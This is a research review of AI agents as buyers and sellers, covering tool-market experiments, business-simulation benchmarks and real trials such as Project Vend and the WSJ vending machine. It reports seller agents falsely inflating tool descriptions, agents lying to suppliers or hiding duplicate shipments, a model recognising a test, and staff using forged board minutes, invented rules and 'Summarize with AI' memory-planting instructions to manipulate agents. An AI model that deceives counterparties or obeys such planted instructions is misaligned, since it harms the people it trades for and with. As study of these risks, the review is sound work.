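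With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, task success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, hardly better than picking a tool at random. On Instagram it roughly halved, from 77% to 40%. If every call costs the same, an Amazon buyer would pay about three times as much per successful task. Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini, so favoritism toward their employer's product is unlikely to explain this result. They ran each seller model inside its developer's own agent software, so the difference between sellers could come from the model, the software or both.

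### How useless tools won orders

The sellers running on Gemini copied whichever descriptions had won the most orders. To measure how similar the descriptions became, the team divided the number of words each pair shared by the number of distinct words in the pair. The average over all pairs rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean that every description used the same words. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence as the scraper they had copied.

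Once the descriptions were alike, the buyers relied on position, choosing the first tool on the list for 61 to 79% of the questions, compared with 8 to 25% in the other markets. Because the researchers shuffled the list for every question, this amounted to choosing at random. Weak tools, meaning those that could answer fewer than one question in ten, received between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions. Under the restrained sellers, weak tools received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in a market.

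One of the weak Amazon tools is a database of sellers' contact details, which answers none of the 360 questions. The table shows what happened to it in a market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer.

| Round | Times chosen, out of 360 | How the tool described itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A database of Amazon sellers with email addresses |
| 1 | 0 | The same, in more detail |
| 4 | 10 | A scraper for products and sellers |
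| 6 | 17 | A product scraper that returns price, rating, rank and more |
| 8 | 0 | A seller database again |
| 12 | 40 | A product scraper |
| 19 | 35 | A product scraper that also returns specifications and sales volume |

The seller returned to an honest description twice, in rounds 8 and 14, and each time the orders stopped until it copied the product scrapers again. With the same buyer, the other four seller models ended their runs describing the same tool as a seller database, and it won no orders. Claude Opus 5's description began "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products".

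This market put the honest version at an unusual disadvantage because no buyer asked for a seller's contact details. In a real store, some buyers would ask for them, and a vendor that falsely described its tool as a product scraper would risk losing those buyers.

Tang and colleagues see their results as a case of cheap talk, and the Gemini markets look like babbling, since the descriptions ended up giving buyers almost no information. These markets also match the first half of Akerlof's argument, in which quality is no longer rewarded. The second half couldn't occur because prices were fixed and no vendor could leave. The other 16 markets fit Kartik's model better. False claims could win orders there too, but sellers mostly refrained from making them, as if lying carried a penalty.

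### One added sentence

The team repeated the Amazon experiment for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and different instructions for the sellers. One version added a request that sellers describe only what the tool returns and not claim fields it doesn't deliver. Another replaced the original objective with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected its tool. The table gives averages over rounds 5 to 9.

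| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: task success | Gemini 3.8 Flash: unsupported claims | GPT-5.6 Sol: task success | GPT-5.6 Sol: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 3.9 | 92% | 0.5 |
| Accuracy sentence added | 94% | 0.8 | 93% | 0.6 |
| Revenue depends on selection | 30% | 5.4 | 92% | 0.5 |

The accuracy sentence prevented the collapse and also helped buyers succeed more often than they did with the vendors' own descriptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash can therefore evidently write useful descriptions, and was not simply misreading its evidence.

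This is a much better result than Yang and colleagues got when they asked merchant agents to be honest. Those agents were also told to win at all costs or to match a rival, while the seller here had no competing order. The request here was also very specific, and the seller could check its claims against a record of the tool's output. Tang and colleagues didn't combine the accuracy sentence with the revenue pressure, so it is unclear whether the sentence would still have worked under that pressure. In practice the vendor writes the seller's instructions, and a vendor who profits from inflated claims may leave the sentence out.

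Unsupported claims were an early warning of collapse. In every market that collapsed, they exceeded the highest level seen under the restrained models within three rewrites, while task success in one Instagram market did not fall until round 11. A developer could therefore test a new model as a seller in a few rounds, without waiting for buyers' task success to fall.

### How much can wording do by itself?

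In the tool market, claims and phrasing changed together, but experiments with pairs of tools can separate their effects. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two tools with the same function and added text to the description of one. They ran each test with the tools in both orders and counted how often the model used each tool correctly. The table divides the count for the edited tool by the count for the original.

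| Added text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective function for the purpose, to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| The most effective function for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| To be called whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Developed by Google | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With both models, a tool whose description combined several edits was used more than 11 times as often as the original. The sentence in the top row mixes a boast with something close to an order, and it falls near the unclear line between advertising and prompt injection. The advantage disappears when a competitor edits its description too. When Faghih and colleagues tested a tool with the top-row sentence against one with the combined edits, across ten models, the two were used almost equally.

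Because the two tools were identical, a buyer lost nothing by choosing either. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise can also sell a worse tool. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Four short phrases of uncheckable praise raised a tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini.

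A concrete technical detail, such as a weather tool's "Forecast grid resolution 9 km", helped about as much as a single superlative. This is a problem for the Grossman and Milgrom result, which depends on buyers treating provable claims differently from boasts. But the agents couldn't check the figure on the spot, so to them it was like any other unverified claim.

Neither model ever chose a tool that openly lacked the region or language the task needed, however much praise it carried. But when a tool's stated numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's choice of it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0 to 21%. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file using either a tool with a 5 MB limit or one with a 2 GB limit. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data,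 so this pattern needs a new test. It also depends on the weak tool stating its limits honestly. In the Gemini markets, the weak tools claimed to have the fields they lacked, so the buyer could not see that anything was missing.

The same data help explain why vendors would praise their tools even though they gain nothing from it as a group. With nano, praise multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 23. If two equal tools would each win half the orders, adding praise to only one description raises that tool's share to 23/24, or 96%. The gain of 46 points is 92% of its original share, so praise is worth writing unless it costs more than 92% of the value of the vendor's normal orders. If both vendors add praise, each is back at 50%, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move leaves both no better off.

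### Equal tools and random choice

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked at how models choose between existing tools that do the same job. They collected ten groups of five tools and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of the five could handle. They ran every request five times, so that each tool came first once. If a model chooses tool *i* with frequency *P_i* and there are *K* tools, its bias is

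*δ* = ½ × Σ |*P_i* − 1/*K*|

For example, if one tool gets 60% of the choices and four others get 10% each, *δ* is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The team calculated the same measure for positions in the list and averaged the two. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38. They either kept choosing one provider or, when no tool stood out, relied on position, as the buyers did once the Gemini sellers had made their descriptions alike.

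The best predictor of a tool's success was how closely its description matched the request. Claiming more fields may work because a description that mentions the bestseller rank matches a question about the rank, even if the tool doesn't return it. Promotional wording made little consistent difference in this study. This doesn't necessarily contradict the two experiments on added text, because Blankenstein and colleagues compared only 50 existing tools, whose descriptions differ in many ways at once. They could easily miss an effect that shows up when researchers change one sentence.

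Training can also make a model favor a tool before it reads any listing. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B extra training on text full of references to one language-detection tool, and the tool's share of the model's choices within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A vendor might fill the web with text about its tool in the hope that model developers will train on it.

To reduce the bias, the team had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, then chose one of them at random. Of the tools it listed, 99.6% were suitable, and it found 89% of all the suitable ones. This spread orders much more evenly across equivalent tools. But the small model relies on the vendors' descriptions, so it can't tell which vendors are honest. If vendors claim that all ten Amazon tools return the bestseller rank, all ten can pass the filter, and a random choice among them succeeds about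 as rarely as it did in the Gemini markets.

### Warning the buyer

An operator could warn its agent about sales talk. Wang tried this in an earlier, exploratory experiment with five models by adding a note to the agent's standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded clearly, choosing the heavily promoted tool 12 percentage points less often. Labeling the promoted tool itself "Sponsored" worked better, lowering its share by 26 to 34 points with four of the five models. DeepSeek-V3 hardly reacted to either the note or the label. The label probably works better because it identifies which tool to distrust.

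Tang and colleagues cite Wang's work as evidence that warnings to buyers have little effect, but it supports a narrower claim. The warning in that work was about commercial partnerships, not false claims, and all five models are older than the buyers in the tool market. A more specific warning might help more when only one seller is lying, but when all ten descriptions make the same claims, even a very suspicious agent cannot tell which are false.

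Changing the format of the listing helped more. When Wang replaced sales prose with fields that stated each tool's limits, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. Most of the gain came from weakening the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the prose contained no praise. A false number in a field would presumably mislead an agent as much as a false sentence, unless the marketplace checks it.

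### What the tool market leaves out

Tang and colleagues told the buyers that all tools cost the same, so any change in the buyers' choices comes from the descriptions. This also removes a cue that real buyers would use. Prices could help buyers if a vendor with a good tool offered a cheap first call to prove it, but they could also hurt, because a vendor with a bad tool may have lower running costs and could undercut everybody, as in Akerlof's market.

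The buyers also saw no vendor names or usage counts, both of which could have protected the best tool for a while. It won most of the orders under the vendors' descriptions, and showing buyers that record might have kept them choosing it after its competitors began to copy it. But usage counts would also have made the contact database look more popular each time it was sold as a product scraper.

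Memory is probably the most important omission. The buyers started afresh for each question, and their sessions ended before any data arrived. A missing field is easy to notice, so an agent that kept notes would learn within a few calls that the contact database returns no product data. The 30% success rate therefore applies to buyers that never learn from earlier purchases. An operator could let them learn by keeping a simple log, though this would help less against a tool that returns the right field with a wrong or outdated value.

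In a real store, different models would write the descriptions. A seller that inflates its claims might do better among honest sellers, because fewer competitors would make the same false claims, and buyers as a group might lose less. The experiment can't confirm either possibility, because all ten sellers in every market were of the same kind. The questions were also spread evenly over the 12 fields, so the specification table counted as much as the price. A simple search scraper would disappoint customers less if they mostly wanted prices.

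The Apify store was not in this state when the team collected tools from it. Buyers relying on the vendors' own descriptions succeeded on 87 to 89% of the Amazon questions and never chose a weak tool.

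## Year-long business simulations: overcharging, short delivery and defective goods

In the tool market, each session ended before any data arrived, so a buyer never found out that a seller had cheated it. Year-long business simulations continue after payment. Goods arrive, customers return some of them, and the agent decides whether to reorder from the same supplier. Researchers can therefore study cheating on delivery and whether an agent learns from it.

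*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models by having each run an online retail business for a simulated year, five times. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which owns the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, and the products and suppliers come from platform data. An agent starts with ¥100,000, can run up to four stores at once and tries to end the year with as much money as possible. It buys stock from a list of 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Every product category has at least seven honest suppliers and at least two fraudulent ones. The list gives names, email addresses and product categories, but no prices or ratings. The agent's instructions warn that not all suppliers are honest or perform as agreed.

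### Suppliers that an agent can't talk round

Fixed rules set each supplier's price and concessions and decide whether it accepts an offer or walks away. A language model then turns each decision into a chat message, which must state the price the rules set.

Take a health supplement with a market price of ¥199.75. One honest supplier opens at about ¥149.81 and will not go below ¥101.27, a floor that the agent never sees. When the supplier rejects an offer, the rules lower its quote by a share *λ* of the remaining gap, with a little random variation:

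new quote = old quote − *λ* × (old quote − floor)

With *λ* at 0.3, the quote would fall from ¥149.81 to about ¥135 and then to ¥125. *λ* is larger when the supplier urgently needs the sale and smaller when the agent raises its bids quickly, so an eager agent pays more. The agent's arguments have no effect because the formula doesn't include them. GPT-5.6 Sol once reminded this supplier that it had paid ¥103.11 last time and asked for the same price again. The supplier praised the agent's consistency and quoted ¥118.92, and the agent eventually paid ¥116.74.

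If a language model played the whole supplier, an eloquent agent could persuade it to sell below its minimum price, and the simulation would partly measure persuasion. The fixed rules prevent this because every purchase must be at the price they set, even if the language model misstates it. An agent that makes the same offers also gets the same prices in every run. The supplier's wording still varies, which makes the fraud results somewhat random because some scams are recognizable mainly by their wording.

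### Five scams

Every fraudulent supplier runs one scam all year.

| Scam | Suppliers | What the supplier offers | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Prices near 30% of the market price for a one-time ¥1,000 fee | No member prices, and no goods at all until it pays |
| Future discount | 31 | A next order at 20–40% of the market price if the agent accepts today's quote | The usual quote next time |
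| False urgency | 30 | A last batch, with rival buyers waiting and a price rise next week | An inflated price |
| Short delivery | 30 | An ordinary deal | 60–70% of the units it paid for |
| Defective goods | 30 | An ordinary deal | Goods that customers return at least 40% of the time |

In the first three scams, suppliers make their money before the deal closes. The lowest price they will accept is higher than an honest supplier's, by an average of 22% across product categories. For the supplement, it is ¥110.26 instead of ¥101.27. Their opening quotes look normal, but they concede only 0.8 to 1.7% of the market price per round, compared with 3.9 to 9.9% for honest suppliers. An agent that bargains for several rounds can notice this, but one that accepts early can judge the supplier only by its sales talk.

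In the other two scams, the supplier delivers too little or sends defective goods. These suppliers have the same minimum prices as honest ones, lower their offers at the same pace and write ordinary messages, so the agent has nothing to detect until the goods arrive. Selling defective goods as sound ones is a form of product substitution, which needs no insider whether the buyer is an AI agent or a person.

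### What a short delivery costs

Suppose the agent orders 100 packs of the supplement at ¥112 each and pays ¥11,200. If 65 packs arrive, each one has cost

¥11,200 / 65 = ¥172.31

which is 54% more than the agreed price. In general, a price *p* becomes *p*/*s* when a share *s* of the order arrives. The overpayment is 43% if the supplier ships 70% of the goods and 67% if it ships 60%.

Hard bargaining can't make up for this. To match an honest supplier at ¥112, a dishonest one would have to sell at ¥72.80, far below its price floor. The agent would have done better to accept an honest supplier's opening quote of ¥149.81 without bargaining. But the agent can still profit by selling each pack for about ¥199.75, so its accounts don't show an obvious loss.

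In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen from Vertex Supply at ¥112 each. Six days later 103 arrived, which raised the effective price to about ¥163 per pack. The arrival notice listed the supplier and the number delivered, but not the number ordered. The agent saw the two quantities at different times and never compared them. A three-way match would have done so. The agent placed 17 orders with short-delivery suppliers over the simulated year.

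### How much money went to fraudulent suppliers

Fan and colleagues measure what share of each agent's spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. It ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The table shows nine of the 18 models. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Share of spending | Paid to fraudulent suppliers per run, ¥1,000 | Final assets, ¥1,000 |
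|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | 0.4 ± 0.9 | 259 ± 111 |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | 1.99% | 10.6 ± 17.1 | 301 ± 124 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.46% | 49.7 ± 89.2 | 805 ± 188 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 6.13% | 57.8 ± 78.3 | 416 ± 111 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.85% | 67.4 ± 150.8 | 165 ± 134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | 535.6 ± 504.0 | 702 ± 616 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | 689.1 ± 376.0 | 1,431 ± 314 |
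| GLM 5.2, maximum reasoning effort | 19.68% | 46.9 ± 40.1 | 115 ± 71 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | 13.1 ± 17.6 | 1.1 ± 11 |

Most of the ranking is unreliable because each model had only five runs and results varied widely between them. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers was greater than the average share. Qwen3.7-Max is an extreme case. Its averages imply that it bought from a fraudulent supplier in only one of its five runs, and from just one such supplier. That supplier received about half of the agent's spending that year, which is enough to produce the 9.85% average.

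Claude Opus 4.7 contacted about 25 fraudulent suppliers in five simulated years and placed only one order with them. This is probably not just luck, because at the median model's rate of 22% it would have bought from five or six. GPT-5.6 Sol bought from 31.7% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted. No model was much better than chance at choosing whom to contact, so the differences arose between the first message and the order.

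Claude Opus 4.7 may not have recognized the fraud, though. It was also the hardest bargainer, and an agent that drops suppliers who won't lower their prices will avoid many of the overcharging scams without suspecting anything. The records don't show which explanation is right, because they look the same whether an agent detects a scam or simply stops replying.

Suppliers of defective goods made up only a fifth of the fraudulent suppliers but took 53.4% of the money that went to the group. Short-delivery suppliers took the second-largest share. Agents paid the membership fee only three times in 90 simulated years.

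### Why the biggest earner could afford to be cheated

GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It paid fraudulent suppliers about fifty times as much as Qwen3.5-Plus did, but these payments were a smaller share of its spending than of Qwen3.5-Plus's.

An agent usually gets something it can sell from a fraudulent supplier, so it doesn't lose everything it paid. Weak bargaining with honest suppliers can cost as much as some of the scams. Fan and colleagues score bargaining by how far a deal moves from the market price towards the supplier's floor. Claude Opus 4.7 covered 81% of that distance on average and Kimi K2.6 60%. On the supplement, those averages would mean prices of about ¥120 and ¥141. The ¥21 difference is more than twice the ¥9 that an overcharging supplier adds to its floor.

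Defective goods also do little damage in this simulation, because returned items go back into the warehouse and the agent can resell them. The paper gives a formula for the profit on each item that a customer keeps. For a ¥100 item with ¥1.50 postage, raising the return rate from 5% to 40% lowers that profit by only about ¥2, before extra storage costs and harm to the store's reputation. A real shop could not keep reselling a faulty phone, so the simulation probably understates the harm from this scam, which took the most money.

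### Why the agents kept going back

Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 (83%) were for an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice in a run. Repeat orders are normal in retail, so this figure alone doesn't show that the agents learned nothing. The equivalent figure for honest suppliers, calculated from the paper's totals, is about 91%, so the agents may have abandoned fraudulent suppliers slightly more often than honest ones.

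For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of deals in the second half of the year than in the first. The share rose by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell only for Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 0.3 points. The cause is unclear, but it may be partly that every supplier closes after 10 to 20 completed orders, so agents lose honest suppliers and have to find new ones.

Several features of the simulation make learning hard. The agent pays in full as soon as it agrees a price, so it can't withhold payment when the goods arrive, and it can't claim a refund from the supplier.

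The simulation also pools all stock of the same item. Suppose customers normally return 10% of an item, and a quarter of the agent's stock came from a defective-goods supplier whose units come back 40% of the time. The return rate for the whole pool becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%

The honest supplier's units now have a 17.5% return rate too, so the agent can't tell from the returns who sent the bad units. No message names the supplier of a bad lot. The agent can use a tool to list the suppliers that delivered the item, but this identifies who sent the bad units only if there was a single supplier.

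Even then, the evidence can arrive too late. GPT-5.5 bought 12 phones from a supplier called Crystal Direct for ¥720 each. Before reordering, it checked the returns and found that none of the four phones it had sold had come back. It called the return history "clean" and ordered 20 more at ¥740. The check was sensible but too early, because returns take three to seven days to arrive. Ten days after the reorder, customers were sending back half of the phones sold from the first lot.

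The agents also failed to learn from prices they had paid themselves, so hidden information doesn't fully explain why they overpaid. When reordering an item from an honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models exceeded their own best earlier price by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The prices they paid tended to rise over the year, although the suppliers' minimum prices never changed. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview clearly improved. Alibaba makes both that model and the benchmark, but fixed rules produced the score.

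The agents' limited memory is a likely cause. When an agent's working text approaches 128,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), the simulation deletes the oldest messages, including old prices and order confirmations. The agent can save up to 20 notes, but the models used only 2.1% of their actions on notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one. A note of the order for 150 packs of ibuprofen would have been enough to reveal the short delivery.

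*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gives buyers better terms. It simulates 90 days of trade among six companies in a coffee supply chain, all run by AI agents. One of the two farms has lower production costs but often ships late or short, while the other is reliable. Agents aren't told this but can learn it from experience. Buyers normally pay 30 days after delivery and can return recent goods within 14 days, so they can count a shipment before paying for it. The main score is net income, which doesn't separate the effect of these terms from that of good pricing or buying at low prices. Rerunning E-Commerce Bench with payment after delivery would test the effect of payment timing more directly.

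### Vending-Bench 2, where words can change the price

Andon Labs still runs *Vending-Bench 2*, an older and simpler test, on new models. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and then substitute a worse one (bait-and-switch). Reliable suppliers can also go out of business, and deliveries can be late.

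GPT-6 Astra has the highest average final balance on Vending-Bench, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. An agent's losses to dishonest suppliers can't be worked out from its final balance, so these results can't confirm or contradict the fraud figures from E-Commerce Bench.

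Success in one simulation also doesn't guarantee success in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol ended E-Commerce Bench with more than five times the assets of Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better in Vending-Bench 2, with $10,937 against GPT-5.6 Sol's $9,619.

Language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 without fixed pricing rules, and buyers have obtained lower prices by lying to them. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The same lie would have gained nothing in E-Commerce Bench. Some of the money buyers make in Vending-Bench 2 therefore comes from deceiving suppliers. This makes the benchmark a less clean measure of buying skill but perhaps a more realistic market, since human wholesalers also match competitors'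 quotes and don't always ask for proof.

The buyers also cheated on deliveries. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A supplier would therefore have some reason to doubt a buyer agent that says only 65 of 100 units arrived.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test and remembered details from the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Such suspicion might protect an agent from fraud, but it also makes the agent miss good deals. The result is also a poor guide to how the model would treat a real supplier, because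 it might trust a real one more.

### Fraudsters that never adapt

E-Commerce Bench simulates a more dangerous market than an ordinary one, so its percentages are not forecasts for real markets. More than a quarter of its suppliers are fraudulent, which is probably far more than most companies encounter. Its buyers also lack protections that many real buyers have, such as customer reviews, samples, refunds and courts.

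The simulation's fraudulent suppliers, however, are unusually easy to catch. A short-delivery supplier ships at most 70% of every order, starting with the first. A real one could deliver several small orders in full to earn trust and then cheat on a large one. It could also ship 95% every time, which would raise the buyer's real cost by about 5% and look like a counting error. Suppliers in the simulation also can't return under a new name after a buyer stops ordering from them.

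The fraudulent suppliers' messages come from a small language model that follows a script. The membership-fee scam almost never worked, which may mean that agents recognize it, or only that the script was unconvincing. A real fraudster could refine the pitch beforehand by testing it on the same model that the buyer uses.

Above all, the simulated suppliers never switch to a more profitable scam. The simulation assigns about 30 suppliers to each scam, whether or not the scam works. Real fraudsters would presumably give up on membership fees and move to defective goods or short delivery, which the agents rarely noticed in time. The Gemini sellers in the tool market adapted in a similar way.

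## Real purchases with real money

In simulations, researchers decide how each supplier cheats, whereas people who deal with an agent in a real market can try whatever they like, and the agent's mistakes cost somebody money. Only a few trials in real markets exist, and most involved small sums. Audits of companies that sell access to AI models add more direct evidence of how real sellers behave.

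### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock and what to charge, and employees sent it requests through Slack.

In the first phase, Claudius's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, which posed as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge with real goods. This phase therefore couldn't test how an agent handles a dishonest supplier.

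Claudius lost money mainly by selling too cheaply. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Anthropic reports that the shop's steepest loss came from a large purchase of cubes that Claudius then sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

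Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now compare suppliers on real websites but could not pay them, so a person had to handle every purchase. Weeks with a loss became rare.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before promising it. Claudius's quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, which made selling at a loss less likely. The agents in E-Commerce Bench often lost track of what they had paid for items.

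Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved almost nine in ten requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor helped little and may have done harm, probably because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

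These changes overlapped with the switch to better models, and no second shop ran without the changes for comparison. Employees had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic's ranking of what worked is therefore based on judgement rather than measurement.

### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an AI agent, in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, describes the experiment in the Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

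The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. While only a few colleagues were in the chat, it was strict and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another colleague cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

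Staff also talked Claudius into buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It approved buying a live fish and bottles of wine too, and gave all of these away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. A person had to approve each purchase in this version, but that person was Stern, who was testing the agent and had little reason to stop it.

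The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash as its supervisor, and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. It refused price cuts at first. Then Long produced a document stating that the business existed partly to bring employees "fun, joy and excitement", along with forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

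Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a real board member. But after more discussion, Seymour accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had grown too long for Claudius to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers the public.

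In both shops, the manipulators were mostly customers and staff who wanted free or cheap goods, so the trials are only indirect evidence about dishonest sellers. A supplier could forge a safety certificate as easily as Long forged minutes, and a seller agent could send 140 messages with little effort. But an outside supplier normally can't access a company's internal chat, where a claim to speak for the board is more believable. A company can also limit how long its agent talks to any supplier, which is harder to do with its own employees.

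### Project Deal: a stronger agent gets a better price

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, bargained and closed deals in Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

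Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but people carried out the deals from only one. In that version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, so the comparison between the models depends on deals that nobody carried out. The employees didn't know which version was real until after they had answered a survey.

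For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker buyer cost a person roughly 12% of the price. Some gaps were much larger. The same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike from an Opus seller and $38 for it from a Haiku seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so employees apparently couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

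People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Second-hand goods have no obvious correct price, which may explain why people didn't notice a difference of a few dollars. With new goods, they could at least look up what other shops charge.

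A seller with a better agent can evidently earn more without lying. We can't learn much from the trial about dishonest sellers, because its sellers were colleagues of the buyers and would meet them in person to hand over the goods. One purchase went wrong without any manipulation, when an agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

### Fake shops

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested whether an agent would pay a criminal. Its researchers used an AI website builder to create a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. They then opened the shop in Perplexity's AI browser Comet, which can click and fill in forms by itself, and told the browser to buy an Apple Watch.

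In some runs, Comet found the watch, put it in the basket and entered the user's saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. In others, it detected something suspicious and refused, or asked the user to complete the payment. Guardio's *Scamlexity* doesn't give the number of runs or how often each outcome occurred. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that the browser stopped only occasionally. The test shows that the failure was possible, but we can't calculate a rate from it.

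The researchers also took Comet to the fake shop themselves, much as a misleading advertisement might lead a real customer there. They didn't test whether an agent searching for a watch would choose such a shop over the real Walmart. Nobody lost money, because the researchers owned the shop. Comet has had more than a year of updates since then.

In January 2026, the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, and its new owner took down the website. Fraudsters put up copies of the site to trick people who still wanted the brand's shoes. Some of the copies turned up in ChatGPT's shopping advice, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security research institute. Ask Silver, a service that checks websites for scams, made this public in June.

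*'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a warning from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, estimates that AI recommendations sent hundreds of visitors a day to copycat shops. The shops took payment for goods that never arrived. The warning doesn't include how many visitors paid or how much they lost.

National Trading Standards blames criminals who "poison" AI models by planting documents in their training data. It cites a laboratory study showing that such attacks are possible, but the study is not evidence that anyone used one here. A simpler explanation for the shoe shops is that a search for the brand would turn up the copies once the real site was gone, and an assistant that summarises search results could repeat them without any attack on the model.

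In this case, a person still decided whether to pay. If an agent had gone from the recommendation to the checkout by itself, nobody would have had a chance to notice the odd web address. Ask Silver's reports don't include a case where an agent did this.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Legitimate companies also try to influence assistants secretly. Microsoft (2026) found them doing this through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now offer. The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, but it may also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, the saved instruction can affect answers in later conversations, where it looks like the user's own preference.

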